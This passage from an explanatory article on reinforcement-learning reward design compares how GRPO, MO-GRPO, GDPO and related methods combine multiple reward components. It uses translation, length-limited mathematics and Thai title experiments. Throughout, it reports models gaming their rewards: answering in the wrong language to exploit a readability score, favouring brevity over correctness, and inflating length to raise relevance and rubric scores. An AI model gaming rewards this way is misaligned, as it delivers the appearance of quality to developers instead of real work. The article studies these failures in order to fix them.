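GRPO lowered BLEURT for all three models, while MO-GRPO raised it or kept it level and still made the text slightly easier to read. For Sarashina, adding the readability component barely reduced BLEURT, from 0.70 when training on BLEURT alone to 0.69 with MO-GRPO. Although GRPO lowered BLEURT, the judge still preferred its Sarashina and Qwen translations to those of the untrained models, so a drop in one component did not always make the translations worse overall.

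Qwen's win rate of 88.8% is harder to explain, because MO-GRPO left BLEURT unchanged and raised readability by only 0.01. The judge's choices must reflect something that these averages do not capture. Ichihara and colleagues treat the win rate as their main measure because no method was trained on it, but they acknowledge that no people rated the translations. The comparison between methods therefore depends heavily on one model's judgments.

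The results for Dr. GRPO suggest that variance is only part of the explanation. Dividing a whole group's scores by one number does not change the correlations within it, so readability has as much influence under Dr. GRPO as under GRPO. Yet readability scores rose much less under Dr. GRPO. One plausible reason is that GRPO moved the models further. The Japanese scores vary by much less than 1, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the advantages, and therefore the updates, larger.

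GRPO's results also depended on group size. When it sampled two translations of each text, it improved both of Sarashina's scores, to 0.67 for BLEURT and 0.77 for readability. With six, readability reached 0.87 but BLEURT fell to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed with group size.

Among the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B showed no conflict between the two scores. GRPO raised its readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left BLEURT at 0.68. For Llama3-8B, GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57, while MO-GRPO raised it to 0.62.

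### What the total reward hides

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same method starting from a different problem. They point out that adding the scores first can hide how much better one response is than another. Suppose GRPO samples responses in groups of two, and each response gets a pass (1) or a fail (0) for content and for style. In one group, the first response fails both tests and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first response again fails both but the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

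| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. GRPO produces the same advantages in both groups, even though passing both tests is better than passing one. When each score is normalized separately, a test that both responses fail contributes 0, while a test that only one passes adds 0.71 to that response's advantage and subtracts 0.71 from the other's. The second group has two such tests, so its advantages are twice as large.

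GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, therefore computes a separate advantage for each component and adds them with weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

It then subtracts the mean of A over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This step stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds components. MO-GRPO has no such step and weights all components equally.

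Normalizing each score separately can still miss differences between responses. Suppose two responses pass only the content test and a third passes only the style test, so each has a total of 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. With equal weights, Liu and colleagues' GDPO formula also gives 0, although they write that it would give non-zero advantages in this case. Each response passes one test and fails the other, so its two normalized scores cancel.

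*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) shows that continuous scores for image captions can lose information too. Normalizing each score separately can distinguish responses that have the same total but different component scores. If the standard deviation within the group is 0.1 for content and 0.3 for style, an extra 0.1 of content adds about 1 to the advantage, while an extra 0.1 of style adds about 0.33.

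*Two is better than one* (2026) provides independent evidence for separate normalization. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two reward signals, one of which measured the model's own certainty. Accuracy stayed at its peak through training when the signals were normalized separately, but peaked early and then declined when they were added before normalization.

### Chinese translation and a language check

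Ichihara and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with BLEURT and TRank, a multilingual readability model. TRank gives harder texts higher scores, so the researchers reversed its sign for training. The table shows the original TRank scores, where lower means easier. Each cell gives BLEURT, TRank and the judge's win rate.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
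| Qwen | 0.73 / −2.73 | 0.71 / −3.20 / 53.9% | 0.73 / −2.98 / 62.4% | 0.73 / −2.85 / 68.1% |
| Llama | 0.69 / −2.44 | 0.62 / −2.98 / 33.2% | 0.60 / −3.15 / 28.3% | 0.71 / −2.55 / 71.7% |

The imbalance was larger for Llama's literary translations than for Japanese. The standard deviation was 1.03 for TRank and 0.08 for BLEURT. If the two scores were uncorrelated, BLEURT's correlation with GRPO's advantage would be only about 0.07.

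Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, according to a language-detection program. The share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

Ichihara and colleagues then tried a simpler fix. They set an output's TRank score to 10, which marks it as extremely hard to read, whenever the program classified it as non-Chinese. This cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% for both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and to 0.6% for MO-GRPO.

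With the penalty, GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, almost exactly MO-GRPO's rate without it. MO-GRPO's rate rose slightly, to 74.0%, so its lead shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5. Most of GRPO's original deficit in this experiment therefore came from one loophole in the readability score. TRank still varied more than BLEURT with the penalty, but it no longer rewarded output in the wrong language.

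A language check only helps once developers know what to check for. MO-GRPO made the problem much smaller without anyone having to specify it, but did not remove it. Developers can use MO-GRPO and a language check together.

### Equal influence is a choice of weights

Normalizing each component is the same as using a weighted sum in which each weight is 1 divided by the component's standard deviation. For the three responses from the first section (accurate A, compromise B and easy but mostly wrong C), the standard deviation is 0.287 for content and 0.330 for style, so normalization has the same effect as weighting content by 1 and style by 0.87. The advantages are +0.17 for A, −0.32 for B and +0.15 for C. B still comes last because MO-GRPO changes the weights but still adds the components.

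Equal influence may also be the wrong goal. Ichihara and colleagues say that safety and style should not count equally, and that one reward model may be less reliable than another. They suggest adding weights but leave the choice of weights to future work. The weights have to come after normalization, as in GDPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any weight applied before it.

The implied weights also change from prompt to prompt. If eight translations of a sentence are almost equally accurate, their BLEURT scores may differ only by measurement error, but normalization stretches those differences to the same size as real differences in readability. With only two translations, a BLEURT gap of 0.001 has practically the same effect as a gap of 0.2. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward. If the reward's standard deviation halves while the noise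 stays the same, a lower bound on the error in the training update quadruples.

Developers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, also rely on it to stabilize components that barely vary within a group. Ichihara and colleagues' code uses 0.0001. With that value, a component that doesn't vary at all stays at zero, but the constant barely reduces the noise in a component whose standard deviation is 0.001, which is ten times larger.

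Pass/fail scores have a similar problem when nearly every response passes. If seven of eight responses pass a format test, the one that fails receives −2.65 for that component and the others receive +0.38 each. If only four pass, each failure receives −1 and each pass +1. A rare failure therefore gets a larger penalty than a common one, even though the model already gets the format right most of the time.

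*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a component's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. In the simplest version, a format score averaging 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight and a correctness score averaging 0.40 keeps 60%. This improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, each based on a single training run.

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) instead treat a component that varies little as noisy and give more weight to those that vary more. Their formula divides the same weighted sum as GRPO by a different number, so it ranks the responses within a group in the same order as GRPO. Readability would still dominate in the translation experiment.

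They tested mathematics under a length limit with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy was 42.2% with their method, 39.0% when they added the rewards first and 38.8% when they normalized each reward separately. Their GDPO run scored 13.4%, below the untrained model's 25.8%. However, Liu and colleagues report better results for GDPO than for GRPO in their own mathematics tests.

A score can vary because responses really differ or because the score is noisy, so variance alone cannot settle this disagreement. Ichihara and colleagues ran a test in which a program chose among 50 options and received three rewards. All three reflected the same underlying value of each option, but with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to create a conflict. Because of the noise, the reward that varied most was the least informative,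 and MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO. In other tasks, the component that varies least may be the noisy one.

A developer who has chosen the weights carefully may not want the algorithm to change them. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the designer's weighted sum and changes only the number that divides it. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between every pair of components, including each component paired with itself. When components rise and fall together, this sum is larger and GRPO's advantages are smaller. *CorrGRPO* replaces the covariances with correlations, so that one component with a wide range of scores no longer determines the size of the update.

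Their change does not alter the ranking within each group, so it would not have stopped Llama from answering in English. In programming tests with seven reward components, it gave the best average accuracy at all four model sizes. Separate normalization made little difference in those tests. GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

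Another option is to measure the scale of each score once, before training. When Ichihara and colleagues used fixed means and standard deviations from the 2021 translation data, the model did not exploit readability either, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But fixed values that suit one kind of text may not suit another, since Llama's average readability was 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media posts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also uses fixed values, because the scores change quickly early in training and recalculating their scale makes the updates unstable.

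### When the components conflict

Ichihara and colleagues also tested general instruction following, with a reward model for quality and a separate score for length. The length score is 1 if the response is within 10% of the length of a reference answer, and lower otherwise. For a 200-word reference, a 400-word response gets 0.55. The length score conflicts with the quality score because the reward model tends to give longer responses higher scores.

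GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. It also had little effect on Llama, whose quality score went from 5.26 to 5.28 while its length score stayed at 0.42.

The formula suggests that this happens because the two components' advantages largely cancel, leaving the model with little training signal. With a correlation of −0.8 between the components, the sum of their normalized scores has a standard deviation of only 0.63, compared with 1.41 if they were uncorrelated.

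Ichihara and colleagues consider staying close to the original model the best outcome when two equally important objectives conflict, but it also means that training barely improved either score. They did not ask the judge to compare these responses, so it is unclear whether GRPO's higher quality scores came from better answers or only from longer ones.

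## Mathematics under a length limit: when changing the weight changes little

GDPO normalizes each component before applying the developer's weights, so the weights should reflect the developer's priorities more faithfully. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this by training models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. A program can check the answers, so any loss of content shows up as lower accuracy.

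### One point for the answer, one for its length

The reward has two components. Correctness is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the whole response, including the reasoning, has at most 4,000 tokens. Length is the style objective, but limiting it also restricts how much a model can work out before it answers.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first two are small Qwen models that the company DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from the development of R1, its much larger reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

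Training ran for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems. Each step used 512 problems with 16 responses to each, and the training program cut responses off at 8,000 tokens. Test responses could run to 32,000 tokens, which made it possible to see whether a model had learned to be brief. The main test was the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B went over 4,000 tokens in 85.6% of its AIME responses.

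### Brevity comes first

In the training curves for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length score rose almost to its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, and rose higher under GDPO than under GRPO.

After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again under GRPO, and the longest response in each batch became much longer. The average length score stayed nearly perfect. Each batch contains 8,192 responses, so ten overlong ones lower the average by only about 0.001.

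The table shows the AIME results. Each cell gives accuracy and the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Both algorithms nearly eliminated overlong responses for the two larger models, but AIME accuracy fell for all three models. On the other four mathematics tests, each algorithm raised accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained no model on correctness alone, so their results do not show how much higher accuracy would have been without the limit.

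*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for the difference between tests. For many combinations of model and test, accuracy rises with response length up to a peak, then levels off or declines. On easier problems, the models may have been writing more than necessary, so shortening their responses did not lower accuracy. AIME problems may need more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

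### Why a smaller weight had little effect

A developer who sees responses become shorter but less accurate would normally reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with four length weights. The table shows the share of AIME responses over the length limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
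| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed the share of responses within the length limit, and lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 slightly reduced that share. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit.

As the length weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 54.7% with GDPO. These gains could be due to chance, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for mathematics.

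They attribute the weak effect of the weights to a difference in difficulty. When one objective is much easier than another, training tends to maximize the easier one unless the weights differ enough to compensate.

Changing the length weight may not change which response has the higher expected reward. Suppose long reasoning solves a problem 50% of the time and short reasoning solves it 20% of the time. With a length weight of w, a long response earns 0.5 on average and a short one earns 0.2 + w. The short response earns more at weights of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5. The long response earns more at 0.25, by 0.50 to 0.45.

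The short response has the higher expected reward whenever longer reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer by less than the weight, w. At a weight of 0.5, longer reasoning would have to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points to have the higher expected reward. If few problems benefit that much, raising the weight to 0.75 or 1.0 changes which response is better on hardly any problems.

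GRPO's normalization can also cancel the length weight w completely. If all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong, only the length component varies. Each total is w times the length score, and dividing by the standard deviation removes w. If four of the 16 responses are within the limit, those four each receive an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, whether w is 1 or 0.25. The same happens when all 16 are correct. With GDPO, the weight does not cancel within the group, but only length distinguishes the responses, so training still favours the shorter ones.

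The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. If DeepSeek-R1-7B produced only the 14.4% of its original AIME responses that were within the limit, in their original proportions, its divergence from the reference model would be log(1/0.144), or about 1.9. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.0005, so the penalty would lower the reward by about 0.001, while the average length reward would rise by 0.21 even at a weight of 0.25.

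The 8,000-token cutoff during training also encouraged shorter responses, because a response that reaches the cutoff usually has no final answer and so earns neither point. Some pressure toward shorter reasoning would therefore have remained even with a length weight of zero.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues then changed the length component so that a response earns the length point only if it is also correct. This is an example of a *conditional reward*, in which an easy component counts only when a harder one reaches a chosen threshold. The table shows the totals when both weights are 1.

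| Response | Original reward | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 |

The only change is that a short wrong answer no longer earns a point. Written as a formula, the new total is

R = correctness × (1 + w × length)

Because the whole expression is multiplied by correctness, a wrong answer always gets 0, as with the product rewards that some simplification systems use. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward, and training no longer favours the shorter ones.

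In the earlier example, a short response now earns 0.2 × (1 + w) on average. Even at a weight of 1, that is only 0.4, so the long response earns more at every weight Liu and colleagues tested. On an easy problem that short reasoning solves 93% of the time and long reasoning 95%, the short response still earns more at all four weights. The conditional reward therefore favours extra length mainly on problems where it greatly improves the chance of success.

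With this reward, DeepSeek-R1-7B's correctness fell only slightly at the start of training, then gradually recovered. The next table compares the AIME results at equal weights. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of responses were too long.

| Reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

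With GDPO, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, to 2.3 points above the untrained model's, but about one response in eight exceeded the length limit, compared with one in 500 under the original reward. On MATH, an easier test, only 1.4% of responses were too long.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how strict the limit is. If 4,000 tokens is only a target for keeping costs down, the conditional reward gives better answers for a moderate amount of extra text. If an application discards anything longer, the developer needs to know how many responses are both correct and short enough. Liu and colleagues report correctness and length compliance separately, so we can only calculate a range for the share of responses that meet both conditions. With GDPO, that range is 52.9% to 53.1% for the original reward and 45.4% to 57.7% for the conditional one,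 so either could be better under a strict limit.

GRPO gained less, as its AIME accuracy rose but its average over the five tests stayed at 68.3%. Lowering the weight on the conditional length component to 0.5 raised that average to 70.4%, matching GDPO at a weight of 1. However, an average of 17.1% of GRPO's responses were then too long, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's.

Liu and colleagues say that weights behave more predictably with the conditional reward. Their GRPO results support this, since the share of overlong AIME responses rises steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight falls from 1.0 to 0.25. With GDPO, the share jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight falls to 0.75, then rises by only 0.9 points as it falls to 0.25. AIME accuracy does not improve with these longer responses.

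### Other ways to reward brevity

Other researchers have also found that a simple preference for short answers damages accuracy. In early experiments for *Think Right* (2025), rewarding shorter reasoning made accuracy fall drastically along with length. The final design gives correctness a high weight and rewards brevity only in correct answers. Correct answers longer than the group's median still get a small bonus, so the reward doesn't drop sharply when reasoning is slightly longer.

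A conditional reward can still fail if it measures length relative to other responses. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) examined an earlier method that penalizes correct responses more the longer they are relative to others in their group. Training accuracy fell at first while total reward rose. One likely reason is the lack of a fixed target. As the model's responses get shorter, the group average falls, so an even shorter response always earns more. Under Liu and colleagues' fixed limit, a 2,000-token response earns no more than a 3,900-token one.

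A reward can also scale with length instead of applying a pass/fail limit. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, multiplying the reward by a length factor. On one test, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 60.1% while the average response shrank from 13,213 to 7,923 tokens. GRPO without the length factor reached 57.1% with 11,079 tokens. The shorter average is still almost twice Liu and colleagues' 4,000-token limit, so this result does not show that such a limit could be imposed without lowering accuracy.

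### What developers of released models report

DeepSeek's reports describe similar conflicts in much larger models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with equally weighted rewards for correctness and format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

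language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The language consistency score in *DeepSeek-R1* is the share of words in the target language, so 900 of 1,000 words gives a score of 0.9. *DeepSeek-R1* states that this score is added directly to the total reward, which amounts to a weight of 1. In an ablation, including the score kept the language consistent throughout training. Mathematics results were comparable with and without it, but coding results were slightly worse with it. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

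*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists accuracy, format and language consistency as the rewards in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage. With equal weights, a wrong answer in the right format and language would earn two of the three points. The format and language rewards may still do less damage than the length reward because they conflict less with solving the problem. Once all the responses in a group earn both points, only accuracy affects the advantages.

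DeepSeek's later reports give fewer details. In *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), the reward for reasoning tasks combines rewards for correctness and language consistency with a length penalty. The report describes balancing both length and language consistency against accuracy, but gives no weights. The model scored 83.6% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, compared with 86.1% for its predecessor. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to shorter reasoning, because the difference disappeared when it tested versions from earlier in training that wrote about as much as the predecessor.

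*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same three components, also without giving their weights. Like Dr. GRPO, its training algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. Unlike in standard GRPO, the length weight therefore does not cancel when all responses in a group are equally correct.

DeepSeek also trained a variant, Speciale, with a weaker length penalty. Speciale scored 96.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.1% for the standard model, but used an average of 23,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Its rating on the programming site Codeforces was 2,701, compared with 2,386, but its average output was 77,000 tokens instead of 42,000. DeepSeek kept the stricter penalty for the official model to reduce cost and delay. Speciale also differed in its training data and used an extra method for mathematical proofs, so the weaker penalty may explain only part of the improvement.

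*Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral, discloses a reward bonus of 0.1 when a classifier finds that the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. Mistral also translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages. Together, these changes made the model follow the user's language with little mixing, while its reasoning scores held up. A small weight can therefore be enough for an easy style objective, although the translated problems may also have helped.

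### When no program can check the answer

Conditional rewards work well in mathematics because a program can compare the final answer with the known correct answer. An explanation or a letter has no single correct version, so a developer would need a quality score and a minimum score that counts as good enough.

The quality score may itself be wrong. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. For general tasks, it needed preference-based reward models but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

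## Thai text generation: a meaning reward that produces long answers

When no program can check whether a text is correct, a model can still score how well the text matches its source. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a score as the main reward for training a model to write Thai titles for Chinese news. Training in the Japanese translation experiment raised a style score but damaged the meaning. Here the model exploited the content score instead, and its titles became several times too long.

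Su and colleagues had plenty of Chinese news but few Thai titles. They translated 15,000 Chinese titles into Thai, kept 5,000 for testing, and used the other 10,000 to fine-tune SmolLM3-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters and weak Thai. They then ran GRPO on 100,000 Chinese texts that had no Thai titles, so the reward had to score each output against the Chinese text alone.

### A relevance score with a language gate

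The content component is a *reranker*, a model that search systems use to sort documents by their relevance to a query. Su and colleagues gave it the Chinese text as the query and the Thai output as the document. The reranker judges whether the two match, and its preference for "yes" over "no" becomes the score:

relevance = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the reranker's raw scores for the two answers. If z_yes is higher by 2, relevance is 0.88.

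*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reranker of this type to answer "yes" for relevant documents and "no" for irrelevant ones. A long document can be as relevant as a short one, so this training does little to make the reranker score a title above a whole paragraph. A paragraph can also mention more of the people and events in the news, which may raise its score.

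Su and colleagues therefore added three safeguards:

s = relevance − 0.20 × length penalty − 0.05 × repetition penalty

R = gate × max(s, 0)

The gate is 1 if the output is mostly Thai, with no Chinese characters and little Latin script, and 0 otherwise, so an output in the wrong language receives no reward. The repetition penalty applies when more than 15% of the four-token sequences in an output are repeats.

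The length penalty compares an output's length L with the median length m of the current batch. It starts at 2.5 times the median and rises in a straight line until 5 times the median. If it runs from 0 to 1, its value between those points is

length penalty = (L/m − 2.5) / 2.5

An output four times as long as the median then has a penalty of 0.6, which lowers its reward by 0.12.

### Four versions of the training

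Su and colleagues compared this main configuration with three others. One removed the length and repetition penalties, leaving only relevance and the gate. Another replaced the batch median with an absolute limit that depends on the source text. The last kept the main reward but replaced GRPO with Dr. GRPO. A language model scored the outputs on how well they preserved entities (such as people and places), events and facts, and on how fluent and concise they were, with higher scores being better.

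| Version | Entities | Events | Facts | Fluency | Conciseness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main configuration | 2.33 | 2.89 | 2.36 | 2.19 | 1.74 | 531.7 |
| Relevance and gate only | 1.78 | 2.17 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 866.6 |
| Limit based on the source | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 179.7 |
| Main reward, Dr. GRPO | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 708.9 |

The reference titles average 162.1 characters. With only relevance and the gate in the reward, the outputs were more than five times as long, yet the judge scored them lower on entities, events and facts than the main configuration's outputs.

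The limit based on the source brought the length close to that of the references, but this version had the lowest scores for entities and facts. It even scored lower for conciseness than the main configuration, whose outputs were three times as long. The judge's conciseness score also covers title style and formatting, so a short but badly formed title can still score low. Su and colleagues did not compare these versions with the model before reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell whether this version lost some ability to convey meaning or only failed to improve.

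### Longer text covers more

Other relevance scores have similar weaknesses. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language models' relevance ratings depend on a passage's length even when its meaning stays the same. This fault is related to the length bias of reward models trained on human preferences. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites video search queries. The model learned to add clauses naming several things the user might want, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries with broader keyword coverage. The reward program also cut queries off at a maximum length before scoring them, so text beyond that point did not lower the reward.

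The problem also appears when a reward checks a response against a list of requirements. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the requirements to include something, but length had almost no relationship with whether they met requirements to leave something out. The paper acknowledges that this is only a correlation.

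One remedy is to change the content score instead of penalizing length. A coverage reward measures *recall*, the share of the necessary content that a response includes, but not *precision*, the share of the response that is necessary. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a model trained with the coverage reward alone sometimes wrote a complete answer and then added another, ending each with an offer of further help. Adding a precision objective made medical responses 2.1 times shorter with almost no loss of recall.

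### Why the two length controls act differently

A penalty based on the batch median discourages outputs that are unusually long for the current policy, but it does not fix how long a typical output should be. Suppose the median starts at 162 characters. An output of 532 characters is then 3.3 times the median and loses about 0.06. If the median itself later reaches 532, the same output loses nothing, and the penalty starts only at 1,330 characters. (Su and colleagues measure length in tokens, so these figures are only illustrative.)

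The median length can rise gradually because outputs up to 2.5 times as long as the median are not penalized. If the longer outputs within that limit score higher for relevance, training makes them more likely, which raises the median and allows even longer outputs without penalty. Unlike the relative penalty that kept shortening responses in mathematics, the Thai penalty has no effect below its threshold, so relevance determines whether outputs grow.

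An absolute limit does not move with the policy. Su and colleagues give no formula for theirs, but *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* lists a common form. With a limit T and a margin C, the penalty is 0 up to a length of T − C. Above that it is

length penalty = (L − (T − C)) / C

until it reaches 1 at length T, where it stays. If T depends on the source text, making every output longer raises the penalty for all those above T − C until they reach T. Su and colleagues suggest that their strict limit prevented the model from exploring ways to express the source's meaning in Thai.

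*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also shows that a fixed length limit can harm content. In its mathematics experiments, a limit of 4,000 tokens reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 41.0% to 32.5%.

But limits based on the source can work well in translation. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained translation models on a quality score that needs no reference translation. For one Chinese phrase about drinking whisky, the score was 2.84 for a correct English translation and 5.60 for one that added five pieces of invented advice. A German translation scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English.

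He and colleagues rejected outputs that were in the wrong language or were too long or short relative to the source. In one experiment with Ukrainian, Czech and English, training on the quality score alone lowered BLEURT from 59.4 to 41.4, while training with these checks raised it to 65.9. The length check may have done less harm in translation because a translation's length is easier to predict from its source than a title's. The Thai result comes from one setting, and a looser absolute limit might still work.

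### Reward or optimizer?

The algorithm could also have made the outputs longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the response. If a response has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a poor response less when the response is long. Dr. GRPO also removes this division.

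With the same reward, switching to Dr. GRPO raised the average length of the Thai titles from 531.7 to 708.9 characters. If the division had caused the long titles, the switch should have made them shorter. Su and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the relevance reward, not the optimizer.

The result shows that long outputs can appear without GRPO's length division, but changing the optimizer still made the outputs a third longer. One possible reason is that, among responses with positive advantages, the division favors shorter ones by giving them a larger update per token. If the most relevant Thai outputs were long, removing the division may have allowed outputs to grow longer.

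In a more direct test, Su and colleagues replaced the reranker with Qwen3-8B-Embedding, which converts texts into vectors, and rewarded the cosine similarity between the vectors. Adding text does not necessarily bring two vectors closer together, and the outputs were much shorter. This supports their view that the relevance score caused the long answers. However, most similarity scores fell between 55 and 70, so they separated good outputs from bad ones less clearly than the reranker did. The final model was also weaker.

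### Restoring well-formed Thai

After reinforcement learning, Su and colleagues fine-tuned the model from the main configuration for one more pass through the 10,000 Chinese–Thai pairs from the first stage to restore fluent, concise titles. They call the reinforcement learning stage "semantic mid-training" because it is meant to teach the model to convey the source's meaning, even if the form temporarily gets worse.

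On 5,000 test examples, a language model judge preferred the final model's title in 72.3% of cases and the title from the model before reinforcement learning in 27.6%. The gains carried over to translating 100 long Chinese passages, where the average score for factual consistency rose from 2.68 to 3.52 and completeness from 2.18 to 3.26. Thai fluency barely changed, from 3.24 to 3.28.

Part of the improvement could come from training the final model for four passes through the Thai examples instead of the earlier model's three. Su and colleagues report no run that added only the fourth pass. They also don't report the average length of the final titles, so the evidence that the last stage made them concise is indirect.

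The need for this stage suggests that adjusting the weights would not have been enough. Raising the length weight from 0.20 would penalize outliers more, but a batch of equally long outputs would still receive no penalty. More importantly, no component measured whether an output read like a Thai title. Weights can only change the balance between qualities that the reward already measures, while the 10,000 examples show the model what a title should look like. Su and colleagues did not try a range of weights, so they have not ruled out that a single reward could work. Such a reward would probably need a better component for form.

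### Is a weighted language check a hard constraint?

An earlier study by much of the same team used a weighted sum instead of a gate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B on Tibetan headlines and on translation between Tibetan and Chinese. Their reward is

R = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × language check

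The similarity component compares the output with a reference text. It is 0 when the cosine similarity c is at or below the threshold τ, and (c − τ)/(1 − τ) when c is above τ. The language check is 1 if the output stays in the target language and 0 if it mixes languages.

Similarity alone can permit text that mixes Tibetan and Chinese, because Zhang and colleagues trained the embedding model to give Tibetan sentences and their Chinese translations similar vectors. Replacing a Tibetan word with its Chinese equivalent may therefore barely change the score. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) found a related fault in COMET, a neural translation metric, which can score a translation in the wrong language far above a random sentence in the right one.

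Zhang and colleagues' language check is one term in a weighted sum, so it is not the "hard constraint" they call it. A mixed-language text with perfect similarity scores 1.5, while a purely Tibetan text with similarity below the threshold scores only 1.0. Mixing languages increases the total reward if it raises the similarity component by more than 0.67. If τ were 0.56, that would require a gain of about 0.29 in cosine similarity, so the check is still strong. It also gives a point to fluent Tibetan that has nothing to do with the source, which would get no reward under Su and colleagues' gate.

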